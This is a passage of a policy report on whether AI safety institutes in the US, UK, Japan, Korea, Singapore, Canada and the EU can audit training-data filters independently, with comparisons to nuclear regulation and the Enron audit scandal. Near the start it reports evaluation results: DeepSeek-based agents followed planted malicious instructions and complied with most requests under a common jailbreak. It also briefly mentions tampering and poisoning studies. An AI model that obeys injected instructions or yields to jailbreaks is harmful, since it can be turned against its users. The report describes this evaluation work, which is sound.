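Some of CAISI's best-known public work comes from its mission to assess foreign systems. In September 2025 it published an evaluation of three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It compared them with four American models on 19 benchmarks, including private ones it had helped build, and found that the DeepSeek models lagged on ability, cost and security. Agents running on the most secure DeepSeek model were on average 12 times as likely as those running on the American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their work. With a common jailbreak, that model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Lutnick said the report showed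 that American AI dominates and that relying on foreign AI is dangerous.

CAISI therefore looks like an interested party. It has orders to secure American dominance in standards, and the cabinet secretary in charge of it used its findings to advertise American products. Its evaluators also chose which models to compare and which results to emphasise, and those choices could bias the findings even if every number is right. A reasonable and informed third party could doubt the evaluators' independence on those facts alone.

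There are good replies to these objections. Anyone can download DeepSeek's models and repeat the public tests. Governments and companies considering the models need to know whether an attacker can hijack them, regardless of who tests them. CAISI did not risk losing access, because DeepSeek could not withdraw weights it had already released. CAISI also looks for faults in American models, including through its work with OpenAI and Anthropic.

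These replies justify the measurements better than the choice of what to publish. The public learned about the American companies' weaknesses largely from the companies' own posts, which also described the fixes. It learned about DeepSeek's weaknesses from a US government report accompanied by hostile commentary from a cabinet secretary. If CAISI handled filter audits the same way, an American developer with a leaky filter could expect to be told privately.

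### Reporting to the White House

Critics quoted by ABC News worry that officials could alter or mute findings to suit the technology industry, now that the centre's staff report informally to the White House. Others argue that being closer to the President could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. A better-funded centre could test more models and still have less freedom to report what it found.

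The centre had stopped publishing its research before its move towards the White House came to light in November. Members of Congress began asking in August why reports on the safety of AI systems had stopped appearing, so the new arrangement cannot fully explain the lack of reports. Also in August, the White House completed a voluntary framework for testing the most advanced models. It had still not released the framework in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), so outsiders could not see whether it covers training data.

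The Associated Press compared AI testing with car safety. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crashes cars into walls, analyses the results and sets national standards. Like CAISI, it combines research, rule-making and testing, but it also has legal powers. It publishes its results, so anyone can compare them with real accidents. CAISI has kept the combined role but no longer publishes its results, which makes it harder for outsiders to trust.

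The US government has more leverage over American developers than AISI has. Lutnick, who oversees CAISI, issued the June order to Anthropic, and the White House made the September request to withhold new models from Britain. A company would think carefully before refusing to cooperate with a government that can do this. CAISI therefore has less reason than AISI to fear that a developer will punish it for a harsh finding, and more reason to worry about its superiors.

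### The accord and its auditors

On 29 September 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. The signatories were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, now part of SpaceX (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). The commitments cover internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Ten days later, the President's AI task force said that developers must report security incidents involving their models (Reuters, in The Straits Times).

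In early December the White House reported that the companies had agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December and had set January dates for control standards and board reviews (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). The companies will therefore choose their auditors before the control standards are due.

The reported terms don't give these auditors a right to examine training data. They might still learn something about it by checking internal controls, the procedures a company uses to make sure its staff do what it has promised. For a filter, one such control would be a rule that staff must run the filter on every file, and log that they did, before using the file in training. An auditor who checked the log could find, for example, that the company had run its classifier on only a tenth of the data.

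Confirming that a developer followed its own filtering procedure would be better than relying on the developer's word. It would not show whether the classifier was any good, because a company can follow its procedure perfectly and still leave most of the hazardous documents in the corpus. Measuring that would require sampling the filtered data and counting the hazardous documents that remain. A private auditor would probably also lack the clearances to read the discarded documents.

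The accord's auditors would face a different conflict of interest from CAISI's. They would have had no part in writing the guidance or designing the safeguards, so the self-review threat would be small. But the companies would choose them and presumably pay them, which creates what accountants call a self-interest threat. The day before the accord, the Federation of American Scientists criticised this kind of arrangement. It proposed an independent clearinghouse to accredit and fund assessors, so that they would depend less on the companies they assess.

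### Bills in Congress

A bill by Representative Jay Obernolte would establish CAISI in law and authorise its funding. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the House science committee advanced it in June. A legal basis would make the centre harder for a future secretary to abolish, and steadier funding might let it keep the engineers it would need for an audit. Neither would by itself require a developer to give auditors access to its training data.

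Three other proposals go further. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) explains that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None had become law by early December. They differ in how close they might bring an official to the training data:

- Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, so a developer would have no federal standard for filtering to meet.
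- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model's release. A regulator could use that power to ask for evidence about a filter, if it decided that the claim mattered to the approval.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. They would be the best placed to see a corpus, its discarded documents and the training logs, though most of the measures would take 18 months to start.

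Legal authority to evaluate models does not automatically include authority to inspect their training data. A developer could argue that testing the finished model gives a regulator everything it needs, and a court might agree unless Congress mentioned training data explicitly. Approval before release would also come after pretraining, when a bad filter is expensive to correct, whereas an evaluator inside the company could examine the filter before the training run began.

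All three proposals would put the regulator in the same department as CAISI, whose staff have the government's most direct experience of testing these models. Recruiting them would give the new regulator expertise quickly, but they would have written the guidance, worked with the companies on their safeguards and served under a mandate to promote American AI.

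## How Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Canada and the European Union divide the roles

Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Canada each have a safety institute that, like AISI and CAISI, cannot force a developer to hand anything over. The European Union gave the work to a regulator, the AI Office of the European Commission. The table gives short answers to the same four questions for all five.

| | Who does the research | Who tests models | Can anyone demand training data? | Rule on conflicts of interest |
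|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | Mainly national laboratories and contractors | The institute, which is still building the capacity | Not yet; a planned bill would let the state demand reports | No specific rule known |
| South Korea | The institute, inside a state laboratory | The same institute | The institute has no known power to do so | No specific rule known |
| Singapore | A university centre | The same centre, beside a government agency with its own testing scheme | No known power | No specific rule known |
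| Canada | Grant-funded academics and a government laboratory | Part of the institute's mandate | No, the institute has no regulatory authority | No specific rule known |
| European Union | Outside experts and contractors | The AI Office or experts it appoints | The AI Office can demand records of how a developer filtered its data | Published declarations, and a ban on compromising ties to developers |

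Staff in all five jurisdictions presumably fall under ordinary rules for civil servants or university employees. Those rules deal mostly with money and outside jobs, and would not obviously stop someone from assessing a filter that a colleague designed.

### Japan

Japan founded its AI Safety Institute, J-AISI, in February 2024. Twelve ministries and agencies take part, along with five research or technology bodies, according to a Japan AI Safety Institute presentation (2026). The secretariat is part of the IPA, a public technology agency under the economy ministry and the Digital Agency. The Cabinet Office leads the council that sets the institute's policy.

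The Japanese Cabinet Office's draft plan for strengthening J-AISI, *AISI機能強化の方向性（案）* (2026), described the institute as a "public third party" that verifies AI safety from a neutral position. It also acknowledged that the institute lacked the people and money to build its own evaluation tools or carry out evaluations. J-AISI had 31 staff in April 2026, including some who also held posts at other bodies, and mostly wrote guidance for companies.

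Other organisations did the technical work. The National Institute of Informatics, one of the five partner bodies, made a dataset for improving the safety of Japanese-language models, and J-AISI supplied it to other countries under its own name. J-AISI also paid NEC, an electronics company that sells AI systems, and other contractors to build a tool that automatically checks whether a model produces harmful output. J-AISI's staff therefore have little work of their own to defend. But the institute's name is on the results, so an auditor from J-AISI who found a fault in them would still embarrass the institute.

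Companies also help to improve the tests. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026) describes a task force of about ten private companies that has advised the institute on its open-source evaluation software since October 2025. This is a sensible way to make the software useful, but it also gives companies a say in what the software measures when it may one day be used to evaluate their products.

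J-AISI plans to test models itself, which makes its dual role a more serious matter. The government set aside 8.8 billion yen for the institute's expansion, and Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi has asked for a staff of 200, similar to the size of Britain's institute. Under the Cabinet Office's roadmap, J-AISI is to assess whether models can help with chemical and biological weapons by the 2028 financial year.

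Japan's AI Safety Institute (J-AISI) signed a memorandum with Anthropic in October 2025. The two agreed to share information about evaluating models and to develop tools and benchmarks for measuring their abilities and risks. Under the Cabinet Office's plan, J-AISI would evaluate new products from companies that have signed such memoranda. Anthropic could therefore help write a test that J-AISI later uses to evaluate Claude.

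With a filter, this could go wrong even if everyone acts in good faith. Suppose the partners write a biology benchmark together and Anthropic's engineers use the same list of subjects to decide what to remove from the training data. Claude would score badly on the benchmark, as intended, and still know about any hazardous subject both partners had overlooked. Deep Ignorance has the same weakness, but it wasn't being used to certify a commercial product.

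J-AISI also has a promotional mission. Under the draft plan, its purpose is to make Japan the easiest country in the world for developing and using AI, which creates an advocacy threat much like CAISI's. Its director, Akiko Murakami, is also an executive at the insurance group Sompo. Sompo is presumably a customer of AI companies rather than a rival or a supplier, so the conflict looks modest, but neither the institute's presentation nor the Cabinet Office's plan includes a rule for handling it.

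Nobody in Japan can easily demand training data at present. According to *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* (2026), the AI law that parliament passed in May 2025 mainly promotes the technology. It lets the government investigate companies and give them guidance, but sets no penalty for ignoring that guidance. In November 2026, a government working group acknowledged in its outline for a revision that some companies, which it did not name, had not cooperated with an official inquiry under the law.

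The outline for revising Japan's AI law, reported in 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直しの骨子案、罰則は報告や命令に従わない場合に限る 海外事業者も対象* (2026), would require providers of the most capable models to take safety measures against risks that include chemical and biological terrorism. The law would cover foreign companies with enough users in Japan. The state could demand reports and issue orders, and a company would face a penalty for refusing to report or to follow an order, but not for poor safety measures as such. Officials later added on-site inspections and fines of up to 100 million yen, according to Faisal's *Japan Gives Its AI Law Teeth* (2026).

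Officials might be able to use these powers to obtain a filter's records, although the outline does not mention training data. The working group also wants officials to protect trade secrets, and a developer would surely consider its corpus one. Inspectors also would not find the corpus at a Tokyo sales office.

The outline would also widen J-AISI's role, without specifying how. In April the Cabinet Office already wanted the institute to give technical support to official investigations and to the drafting of rules. If it does all this, one small body will write guidance, build benchmarks with developers, test those developers' models and help the state investigate them. Officials described the plan as taking the best from three foreign approaches: British and American in-house testing, European law, and the reliance of Singapore, Canada and South Korea on open-source software and research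 communities. They did not discuss how the combination would affect the institute's neutrality.

### South Korea

South Korea's AI Safety Institute opened in November 2024 as part of the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI), a state laboratory. ETRI also has two AI research laboratories and a division that commercialises technology. If the safety institute audited a model or filter built by one of those laboratories, it would face a self-review threat, because it would be assessing its parent organisation's work.

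The AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, names the institute and so gives it a legal basis, but its leaders still present it as a helper to industry. At the opening, its director, Kim Myung-joo, promised "a collaborative institution, not a regulatory agency" and said it would keep obstacles out of the way of Korean AI companies going abroad (Asia Business Daily, *Kim Myung-joo, Inaugural Director, "Active International Cooperation"*). In another account of the launch, Kim spoke of helping companies reduce the risks that hurt their competitiveness (Asia Business Daily, *Global Solidarity and Public-Private Cooperation Hub*).

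The institute also works directly with companies. A consortium of industry and researchers started at the same time. In a later interview with Asia Business Daily, *AI Safety Research Director*, Kim said that the institute would develop a system for managing AI risks with LG and other Korean companies. If one of them later cited that system as proof that its model was safe, the institute would be checking a system it had helped develop.

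On its *AISI Leadership* page, the Korea AI Safety Institute compares itself to a "sherpa", a trusted and experienced companion. The comparison suits a research partner, a role the institute has openly chosen. But a sherpa works for the climber, whereas a filter auditor has to be willing to report findings the developer dislikes. Of the four Asian and North American arrangements here, Korea's most clearly puts the institute on the developer's side.

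South Korea's AI Basic Act does not seem to give the institute a way to see training data. In August 2026 ten lawmakers proposed an amendment that would let the state designate and manage high-risk models, arguing that the Act has only general provisions on "high-impact" AI and no separate safety regime for dangerous models. It was one of nine amendments that lawmakers introduced within about six weeks, according to the Korean news report *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지* (안, 2026). Another of the nine concerns training data, but it would only confirm that developers may use non-personal data and would not let officials inspect any training data.

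### Singapore

Singapore's government made an existing centre, the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University, its safety institute. The centre leads national research on technologies that help people trust digital systems. It is funded by the National Research Foundation and the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a statutory board that develops and regulates the country's technology and media industries.

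The Digital Trust Centre lists four initial areas of interest for the institute, including testing and evaluation, and the safe design, development and deployment of models. The institute's stated programme therefore includes the dual role, as AISI's did. IMDA does separate assurance work through AI Verify, a testing framework and toolkit that IMDA's *About Trust Technologies* page presents alongside the institute.

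On paper, this arrangement divides the roles better than Britain's does. University scientists invent and study methods, and a different organisation regulates. If IMDA ever had to judge a company's filter, it could assess a method from the university without reviewing the work of its own staff. But IMDA helps to fund the centre, so scientists there would have some reason to be lenient with AI Verify, or with a company that IMDA wanted to attract. This self-interest threat would come from the government rather than from a developer.

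In IMDA's *Redefining AI safety* (2026), a staff member describes "close interaction between researchers, the regulator, and industry" as a strength of the Singaporean approach. A country of Singapore's size has few people who understand these systems, so keeping them apart might leave each group too small to be useful.

IMDA has also signed a memorandum with Microsoft, which trains its own models. TechNode Global reports that the memorandum covers joint research on AI agents and the development of evaluation methods, tools and benchmarks, including for safety in several languages. The safety institute will join them in exploring a framework for trusted access to the most advanced models. The framework might eventually determine what outsiders can access and who qualifies, but access to a model does not in itself give access to its training data, and neither IMDA nor the institute is known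 to have the power to demand that data.

### Canada

The Canadian AI Safety Institute, which shares the initials CAISI with its American counterpart, belongs to the federal innovation department and divides its research between two organisations. Brooks (2024) reports in *Government of Canada announces Canadian AI Safety Institute* that it launched in November 2024 with money from a C$50 million commitment to AI safety made that April.

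The Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute has two streams of research, according to Law360's *Canada launches new Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*. In the first, CIFAR, a research organisation that also runs the national AI strategy, funds projects that academics propose. In the second, the National Research Council, a government laboratory, carries out projects that the government chooses, on subjects such as cybersecurity or in partnership with other countries' institutes. CIFAR's programme awarded C$2.4 million in 2025, according to Davidson's *A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada* (2026).

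This gives Canada a useful separation between inventors and testers, perhaps unintentionally. If a professor with a CIFAR grant invented a filter, the National Research Council could test it, and the testers would have a different employer and career ladder from the inventor. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada would still lead both streams, and as an innovation department it has its own reasons to want Canadian inventions to succeed. It also plans to do its research "in collaboration with industry", according to its *Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* page.

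The choice of projects creates a smaller conflict of interest. CIFAR takes advice from a research council made up of experts from CIFAR, the national AI institutes, the National Research Council and other partners (Brooks, 2025, *CAISI Research Program at CIFAR announces council membership*). Researchers at those bodies are likely to apply for the grants. The announcement does not mention a rule like the Alignment Project's, which kept sponsors off the judging panel, though CIFAR may well have one.

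Testing is the least developed part of the Canadian institute's work. The mandate covers it, but at the launch a senior official told The Logic, a Canadian news site, that the government was still deciding which risks to check for and whether to seek access to models before release. The institute can't require testing or early access because it has no regulatory authority, as Research Money's *Canadian AI Safety Institute aims to build community of researchers* reports. It funds research and informs policy, so it has few conflicts of interest but very little to audit.

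### The European Union

The AI Office enforces the parts of the EU's AI Act that apply to general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. The Act requires developers of these models to keep technical documentation that covers how they curated their training data, and it lists filtering as an example of curation. The Commission can demand this documentation and any other information it needs to check compliance, and can fine companies that do not comply.

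An official could therefore ask which classifier a developer used, at what threshold, and on how much of the data. It is less clear whether the official could ask for 10,000 randomly chosen documents from the corpus. The Act lets the Commission access a model, including its source code, to evaluate it, but does not expressly mention the training corpus. A developer could argue that documentation is enough, and the Commission could reply that a sample is necessary information. Developers of many openly licensed models don't have to produce the documentation unless the model poses a systemic risk, even though filtering matters most for open-weight models.

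The Commission may evaluate a model with its own staff or appoint independent experts, who can come from a scientific panel that also advises the AI Office and can alert it to serious risks. The panel has 60 members, whom the Commission appointed on 1 June 2026 for renewable two-year terms, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. The rules that govern them are in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), and they are the most detailed conflict-of-interest rules in any of the five arrangements:

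- During their term, members may not work for a provider of AI systems or general-purpose models, or have a contract with one, that could affect their independence.
- They must declare any interest that could compromise their independence or that others might reasonably perceive as doing so, including relevant circumstances of close family members. They must update the declaration when things change, and the Commission publishes it.
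- The Commission must consider possible conflicts when it assigns a task, and the panel's secretariat has to identify and manage them.
- When the Commission appoints a member to evaluate a model, it must ask whether this would affect the member's impartiality in any task already under way on the panel. If so, another member takes over that task.

The wording about what others might perceive resembles the accountants' idea of independence in appearance. The last rule directly addresses one form of the dual role, in which the same expert may both advise the regulator and evaluate models for it. For example, the Commission might ask a member who is preparing an opinion on whether certain models pose a systemic risk to test one of them. If the Commission sees a problem with this, the member does the test and somebody else writes the opinion.

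However, the rules mainly target ties to companies. A professor who invented a widely used filter but never took a developer's money could join the panel. The October 2024 draft required experts to have no conflict of interest at all, but the Commission narrowed this in the final version to independence from providers, as LexisNexis' *EU AI Act secondary legislation* (2025) explains. The professor would probably still have to declare the filter as an interest, and the Commission could keep them off cases involving it, but exclusion would not be automatic. This seems a reasonable compromise, given how few people know the subject.

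The article on independence also sets no waiting period, so an expert could leave a developer one month and join the panel the next. Confidentiality duties protect a company's secrets, but they do little to address an expert's loyalty to a former employer.

The panel can request a developer's information through the AI Office. One member leads the request, and at least a third of the panel must support it. The AI Office then weighs the need for the information against the company's trade secrets. Only the lead member and assigned helpers, normally at most two, may see what the company sends, and they must first explain how they will protect it. These limits would suit a review of the documents that a filter removed, which should not circulate, but they would suit the rest of an audit less well because three people can read only a small sample of a corpus.

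The AI Office also pays for research on evaluation. In 2025 the Commission invited bids for about €9 million of technical assistance on AI safety, part of it for modelling and testing chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. A contractor who writes a biological benchmark for the AI Office would be an obvious choice to run it on a real model. But if a developer objected that the benchmark was faulty, the contractor would have to judge a complaint about its own work. Still, the self-review threat is weaker than it would be for an AISI auditor examining a filter that AISI had helped to build, because the contractor would have made only the benchmark, and the company would have made the model being tested.

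### Experience with filtering

None of the five bodies is known to have done joint research with a developer or another institute on filtering hazardous material out of training data. J-AISI's data quality guidebook is perhaps the nearest thing, but it covers how organisations can keep the data behind AI systems accurate and reliable. That is a different aim, because accurate data, such as a paper on enhancing a virus, can still be hazardous.

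An auditor from any of these bodies would therefore face almost no self-review threat over a filter, but would also lack the experience that AISI's researchers gained by building and attacking filters. J-AISI could hire NEC again, and the AI Office could appoint an academic, but some of the academics with the most relevant experience worked on the studies that an audit might need to question.

### The international network

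If AISI has too great a stake in filtering to audit it, an institute in another country might do so. The institutes could arrange this through the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which they set up in November 2024 with members in Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. It has since become the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (UK AI Security Institute, 2026), and Britain coordinates it.

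Its members have run three joint testing exercises. In one, Singapore, Japan and Britain led a test of how well models follow safety rules in different languages. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, presents this test as a way to build a better shared method. The third exercise dealt with AI agents. The UK AI Security Institute lists nine of the ten members as participants, all except the United States. The institute says the exercises aim to refine best practices for testing advanced systems.

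The exercises give institutes practice in agreeing a procedure and comparing results, which a cross-border audit would need. But the participants were checking their own methods, and no developer's claim depended on the outcome. The network's guidance in NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026) covers the automated evaluation of large language models, which measures how a finished model behaves. Neither the exercises nor the guidance would prepare an institute to sample a training corpus.

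A foreign institute could check a method more easily than it could check a company. Canada's National Research Council, for example, could repeat the tampering tests on the Deep Ignorance models, as Rosati and colleagues did, or try the filter on a new subject. Its staff took no part in the original work, so they would not be defending their own results.

An audit of a company's filter would be much harder to arrange through the network. The developer would have to open its training corpus to a foreign government, and no developer is known to have opened one even to its own. The documents the filter removed would raise security questions in both countries. J-AISI plans to use Japan's security clearance system to protect the information it handles, but countries do not automatically accept each other's clearances. After the White House's intervention in September 2026, an American company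 might hesitate to show a foreign institute a model, let alone its training data, before US officials had agreed.

The ten members are also less independent of one another than they may appear. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that several national institutes already use Inspect, AISI's open-source evaluation software. Shared software makes results easier to compare, but a second institute that runs the same tool on the same benchmark may repeat the first one's mistake. A second check of a training-data filter is most useful if the second institute writes its own keyword list.

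Working ties also create a familiarity threat. Britain and Singapore have agreed to cooperate on research into safer AI systems and on frameworks for testing them, according to GovInsider's *Singapore and UK governments partner on AI safety efforts*. Canada's institute helps to fund AISI's Alignment Project. A director who expects AISI to review their institute's work may also soften their criticism of AISI's.

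National interests could also affect a joint finding. In December 2025 the network's members met industry representatives in San Diego to discuss best practices. In its account two months later, NIST wrote that CAISI would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network. Such advocacy is normal in diplomacy, but a developer whose filter had failed could cite it to dismiss a foreign government's audit as political.

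On these facts, the AI Office is the strongest candidate to check a filter that AISI had helped to design. It could demand the records rather than request them, it would not have worked on the filter, and it publishes its panel members' interests. However, it would be enforcing European law, and its experts are not allowed to publish confidential business information, so the British public might learn only that the Commission had closed the case.

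Some developers would like countries to rely on one another's results. In the Japanese consultation of November 2026, Anthropic's local company asked for a system in which one model evaluation and one report would count everywhere. This makes sense for ordinary model testing, because companies would not have to run the same tests for ten governments. But if AISI's verdict on a filter counted everywhere, no other institute would have a reason to check the filter again, and any flaw that AISI missed because it had helped design the method would go unnoticed in every country that accepted the result.

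## How nuclear regulation and financial auditing handle the dual role

Nuclear regulators and financial auditors faced the dual role decades before AI safety institutes existed, and American law treated them differently. In 1974 Congress separated the regulation of nuclear power from its promotion, but it let the new regulator do its own research, some of it now done with the industry. In 2002 Congress barred accounting firms from designing financial systems for companies they audit.

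### One agency to promote and regulate

From 1954 the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both developed civilian nuclear power and licensed the plants. This caused little trouble while there were few plants to license. Then utilities ordered 51 reactors in 1966 and 1967, many of them far larger than any in operation. According to a history published by the AEC's successor, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the AEC's regulatory staff grew by about half between 1965 and 1970, while its caseload grew by about 600%.

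The dispute over emergency cooling hurt the AEC most. A reactor core keeps producing heat after it shuts down, so if a large pipe breaks and the cooling water escapes, an emergency system has to flood the core before it melts. In 1967 an AEC task force conceded that a molten core might break through the containment building, the last barrier around the reactor. Public safety therefore depended on emergency cooling systems, which engineers had barely tested. The AEC planned to study the problem with a test reactor in Idaho, but it diverted money from that project and other safety research to the fast breeder, a new type of reactor it was eager to develop. The AEC's regulatory staff and expert safety advisers complained.

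In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers in Idaho ran preliminary tests on a simulated reactor core 9 inches long, compared with 144 inches for a core in a power plant. When they let the coolant escape and injected emergency water, steam pressure blocked the flow, and about 90% of the water ran out through the break. The model differed too much from a real reactor to prove that real systems would fail. But the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) tried to keep the results from the public and withheld information from the congressional committee that oversaw it. At the time, utilities were pressing the AEC for faster licences, and its chairman was asking President Nixon to support the breeder reactor. The AEC also decided to publish interim cooling standards before its task force had finished studying the problem. After the news came out, the AEC held hearings that took 135 days over a year and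 a half and exposed disagreements among its experts.

The AEC was also hasty about nuclear waste. In 1970 it announced plans to store waste permanently in an abandoned salt mine near Lyons, Kansas, without thoroughly studying the geology. The state geologist and other scientists objected, and by 1972 it was clear that they were right.

This evidence shows the AEC's secrecy and neglect more clearly than unsafe licences. When a reactor at Three Mile Island lost its coolant in 1979, the emergency cooling started working as designed, until the operators reduced it to a trickle. One accident doesn't settle the matter, but the AEC may have been roughly right about the equipment. But by 1971 many people no longer believed its assurances, because it had a reason to give them whether or not they were true.

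The budget also favoured promotion. The Senate Committee on Government Operations' *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974* (1974) reports that in 1969 regulation took 3.8% of the AEC's combined budget for developing and regulating civilian reactors. The share had risen to 14% by 1974, but the regulators still had only one laboratory, worth $1.7 million, while the AEC as a whole owned technical facilities worth $9.7 billion.

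Conflict of interest was only one reason for the split. During the energy crisis of 1973–74, Nixon asked for a separate regulator, partly because he hoped it would license plants faster. President Ford signed the Energy Reorganization Act on 11 October 1974. The act divided the AEC into the NRC and a research and development agency, which became part of the new Department of Energy in 1977 (Wellock and Boyle, *Atomic Fission*, 2025).

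### Research inside the regulator

Congress separated nuclear regulation from promotion but not from research. The administration's original bill would have made the new regulator depend on the development agency's staff or outside contractors for its safety research. The Senate Committee on Government Operations rejected this, arguing that the separation would be incomplete unless the regulator had its own research staff with full access to the development agency's laboratories. The same reasoning applies to AI, because an assessor who cannot run experiments has to accept the industry's results.

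The AEC's safety researchers still depended partly on others after they moved to the regulator. Their office had 54 staff, who managed experiments that contractors ran, mostly in laboratories the AEC owned. After the split, the development agency owned those laboratories, so the committee's bill guaranteed the regulator access to them. AISI has no such guarantee from the companies it tests.

The NRC's research doesn't usually lead it to assess its own inventions. Its researchers develop computer codes that predict how a reactor will behave in an accident, and its licensing staff use such codes to check reactors that companies have designed. An AI safety institute would be doing the equivalent if it built a classifier to search a developer's filtered data for hazardous documents that the filter missed. If the institute built the filter itself, it would be more like a regulator that had designed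 the reactor's emergency cooling system. An institute could therefore do extensive research on detecting hazardous documents without creating much of a self-review threat, as long as developers did not adopt its detector as their filter.

### The memorandum with EPRI

The NRC also does research with the industry it regulates, through the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a non-profit that works on the industry's behalf. The two have cooperated under a memorandum of understanding since 1997. In a staff paper, the NRC (1997) recorded an instruction to consider independence and public perception before starting any cooperative research. The partners renewed the memorandum in 2016 and again in 2021, when they extended it to 30 September 2026, according to Exchange Monitor's *NRC, EPRI Renew Co-Op Research Agreement*.

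The 2021 text, NRC's *Memorandum of Understanding*, divides the work by stage.

| Stage | Who does it |
|---|---|
| Choosing projects and setting their scope, methods and quality requirements | Both, by agreement |
| Paying for and running the research | Either or both, as agreed for each project |
| Checking that the data are sound | Both may cooperate |
| Interpreting the results and drawing conclusions | Each separately |
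| Deciding whether the results affect a regulation | The NRC, independently |
| Distributing the final products | Either, to anyone it chooses |

The stated purpose of the separation is to avoid conflicts of interest "or even the appearance of any conflicts of interest", which is close to what accountants call independence in appearance. EPRI may not act as an adviser to the NRC, and it needs written permission from a senior NRC manager before it can suggest that the NRC endorses a joint study. Nothing the NRC's staff do or approve in a joint project binds the agency when it writes rules or decides on licences.

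If these terms applied to filtering, AISI and a developer could work together to assemble a test corpus, run a filter on it and check the labels. AISI alone would then decide how well the filter had worked, and the developer could not advertise the joint project as approval. In its published research with partners, AISI has not reserved the conclusions for itself. In *Deep Ignorance*, AISI and EleutherAI staff jointly concluded that filtering makes models harder to tamper with. In the poisoning study, AISI and Anthropic staff drew joint conclusions about a risk to Anthropic's own products.

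Data and conclusions are harder to separate than the table suggests. In one programme under the memorandum, NRC staff planned to join EPRI's expert panels on new kinds of reactor fuel and help define the measures engineers use to judge the fuel's performance. The choice of measures settles part of the conclusion. Deep Ignorance had a similar weakness, because the WMDP benchmark shaped both the filter and the test of it.

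In 2005 the NRC's research office and EPRI also jointly published *EPRI/NRC-RES Fire PRA Methodology for Nuclear Power Facilities*, a method for estimating the risk of fires at nuclear plants. Plant owners later used it in applications that NRC staff had to judge, so the NRC was assessing work based on a method it had helped produce. The memorandum's rule against joint interpretation does little to separate these roles, because a method itself contains many judgements about what to count and what to ignore.

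Openness is another weak point. The NRC generally closes meetings when staff may discuss proprietary or unverified information, and it withholds joint data until the final report appears. Neither partner can publish unreleased results in a journal without the other's written approval. This rule could delay unfavorable results but not suppress them permanently, because either partner may end a project with 30 days' notice and the other may continue the research alone. Under earlier research terms, the NRC agreed to return EPRI's data and suspend the project if it could not accept the restrictions EPRI wanted on their use. AISI would also benefit from settling such restrictions before work starts, since its public agreements with developers leave open who controls publication.

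The memorandum is not binding, but the NRC doesn't need a contract to protect it because it has the legal power to refuse licences and demand information from plant owners. If EPRI withdrew from every joint project, the NRC would lose some data and money but could still inspect every plant. AISI would lose access to the models if developers withdrew.

### Separation under pressure

The NRC has become less independent of the promoters of nuclear power since early 2025, although it remains legally separate from the Energy Department. In *How the NRC lost its independence*, Camacho (2026) reports that the White House now reviews the NRC's draft rules before the public sees them, and that Energy Department officials sit on a steering board for rewriting the rules. The President fired a Democratic commissioner in June 2025. Three serving officials told Camacho that the NRC makes major decisions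 only with the consent of the White House or the Energy Department, and sometimes at their direction. The NRC (2026) sees the reforms differently, and in May described itself as "built for speed without sacrificing safety".

The research office has survived. In April 2026 the NRC announced on its *Office of Nuclear Regulatory Research* page that the office would keep serving the whole agency and take over technical training. The threat to the NRC's independence evidently came from the people who appoint its commissioners and review its rules, not from its scientists' work with EPRI. If a British law moved filter audits from AISI to a separate regulator, that regulator would face the same threat if ministers who wanted AI companies to invest in Britain could direct it.

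Guidance from January 2026 brings back the dual role in a milder form. It lets NRC staff observe a developer's work on a reactor for the Energy Department or the military and give feedback on safety. If the developer later applies for a commercial licence, the NRC will review a design that its staff have already commented on. Camacho quotes Steve Burns, a former NRC chair, who approves of the guidance but says the real test will be how the NRC treats designs that the other departments have already passed.

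### Enron and section 201

Congress changed the rules for financial auditors after Enron, an energy trading company, went bankrupt in December 2001. Weeks earlier, Enron had admitted to overstating several years of profits. Its auditor was Arthur Andersen, then one of the world's five largest accounting firms. In 2000 Andersen earned about $25 million from Enron for the audit and about $27 million for other work.

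Some of that other work concerned the transactions that brought Enron down. Three members of Enron's board, Powers, Troubh and Winokur (2002), investigated the partnerships through which the company had kept debts and losses out of its accounts. Their *Report of Investigation* found that Andersen had charged $5.7 million, on top of its regular audit fees, for advice on the LJM and Chewco partnerships. Andersen's auditors were therefore judging the accounting for deals on which their own firm had advised.

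Andersen also had a financial reason to keep Enron as a client, and would have had one without the consulting, because the audit alone brought in $25 million a year. In February 2001 its partners met to discuss whether to keep Enron, and according to an internal summary of the meeting, fees could reach $100 million a year. The following month Andersen took Carl Bass, an in-house expert who had objected to some of Enron's accounting, off the account after Enron complained. The case combined what accountants call self-review, self-interest and intimidation threats, so it is hard to say how much damage the consulting did by itself.

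Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002. Section 201 makes it unlawful for a firm that audits a listed company to provide certain other services to that company at the same time:

- bookkeeping and other work on the company's accounting records;
- designing or installing financial information systems;
- valuations and actuarial calculations;
- internal audit work that the company has outsourced;
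- management or personnel functions;
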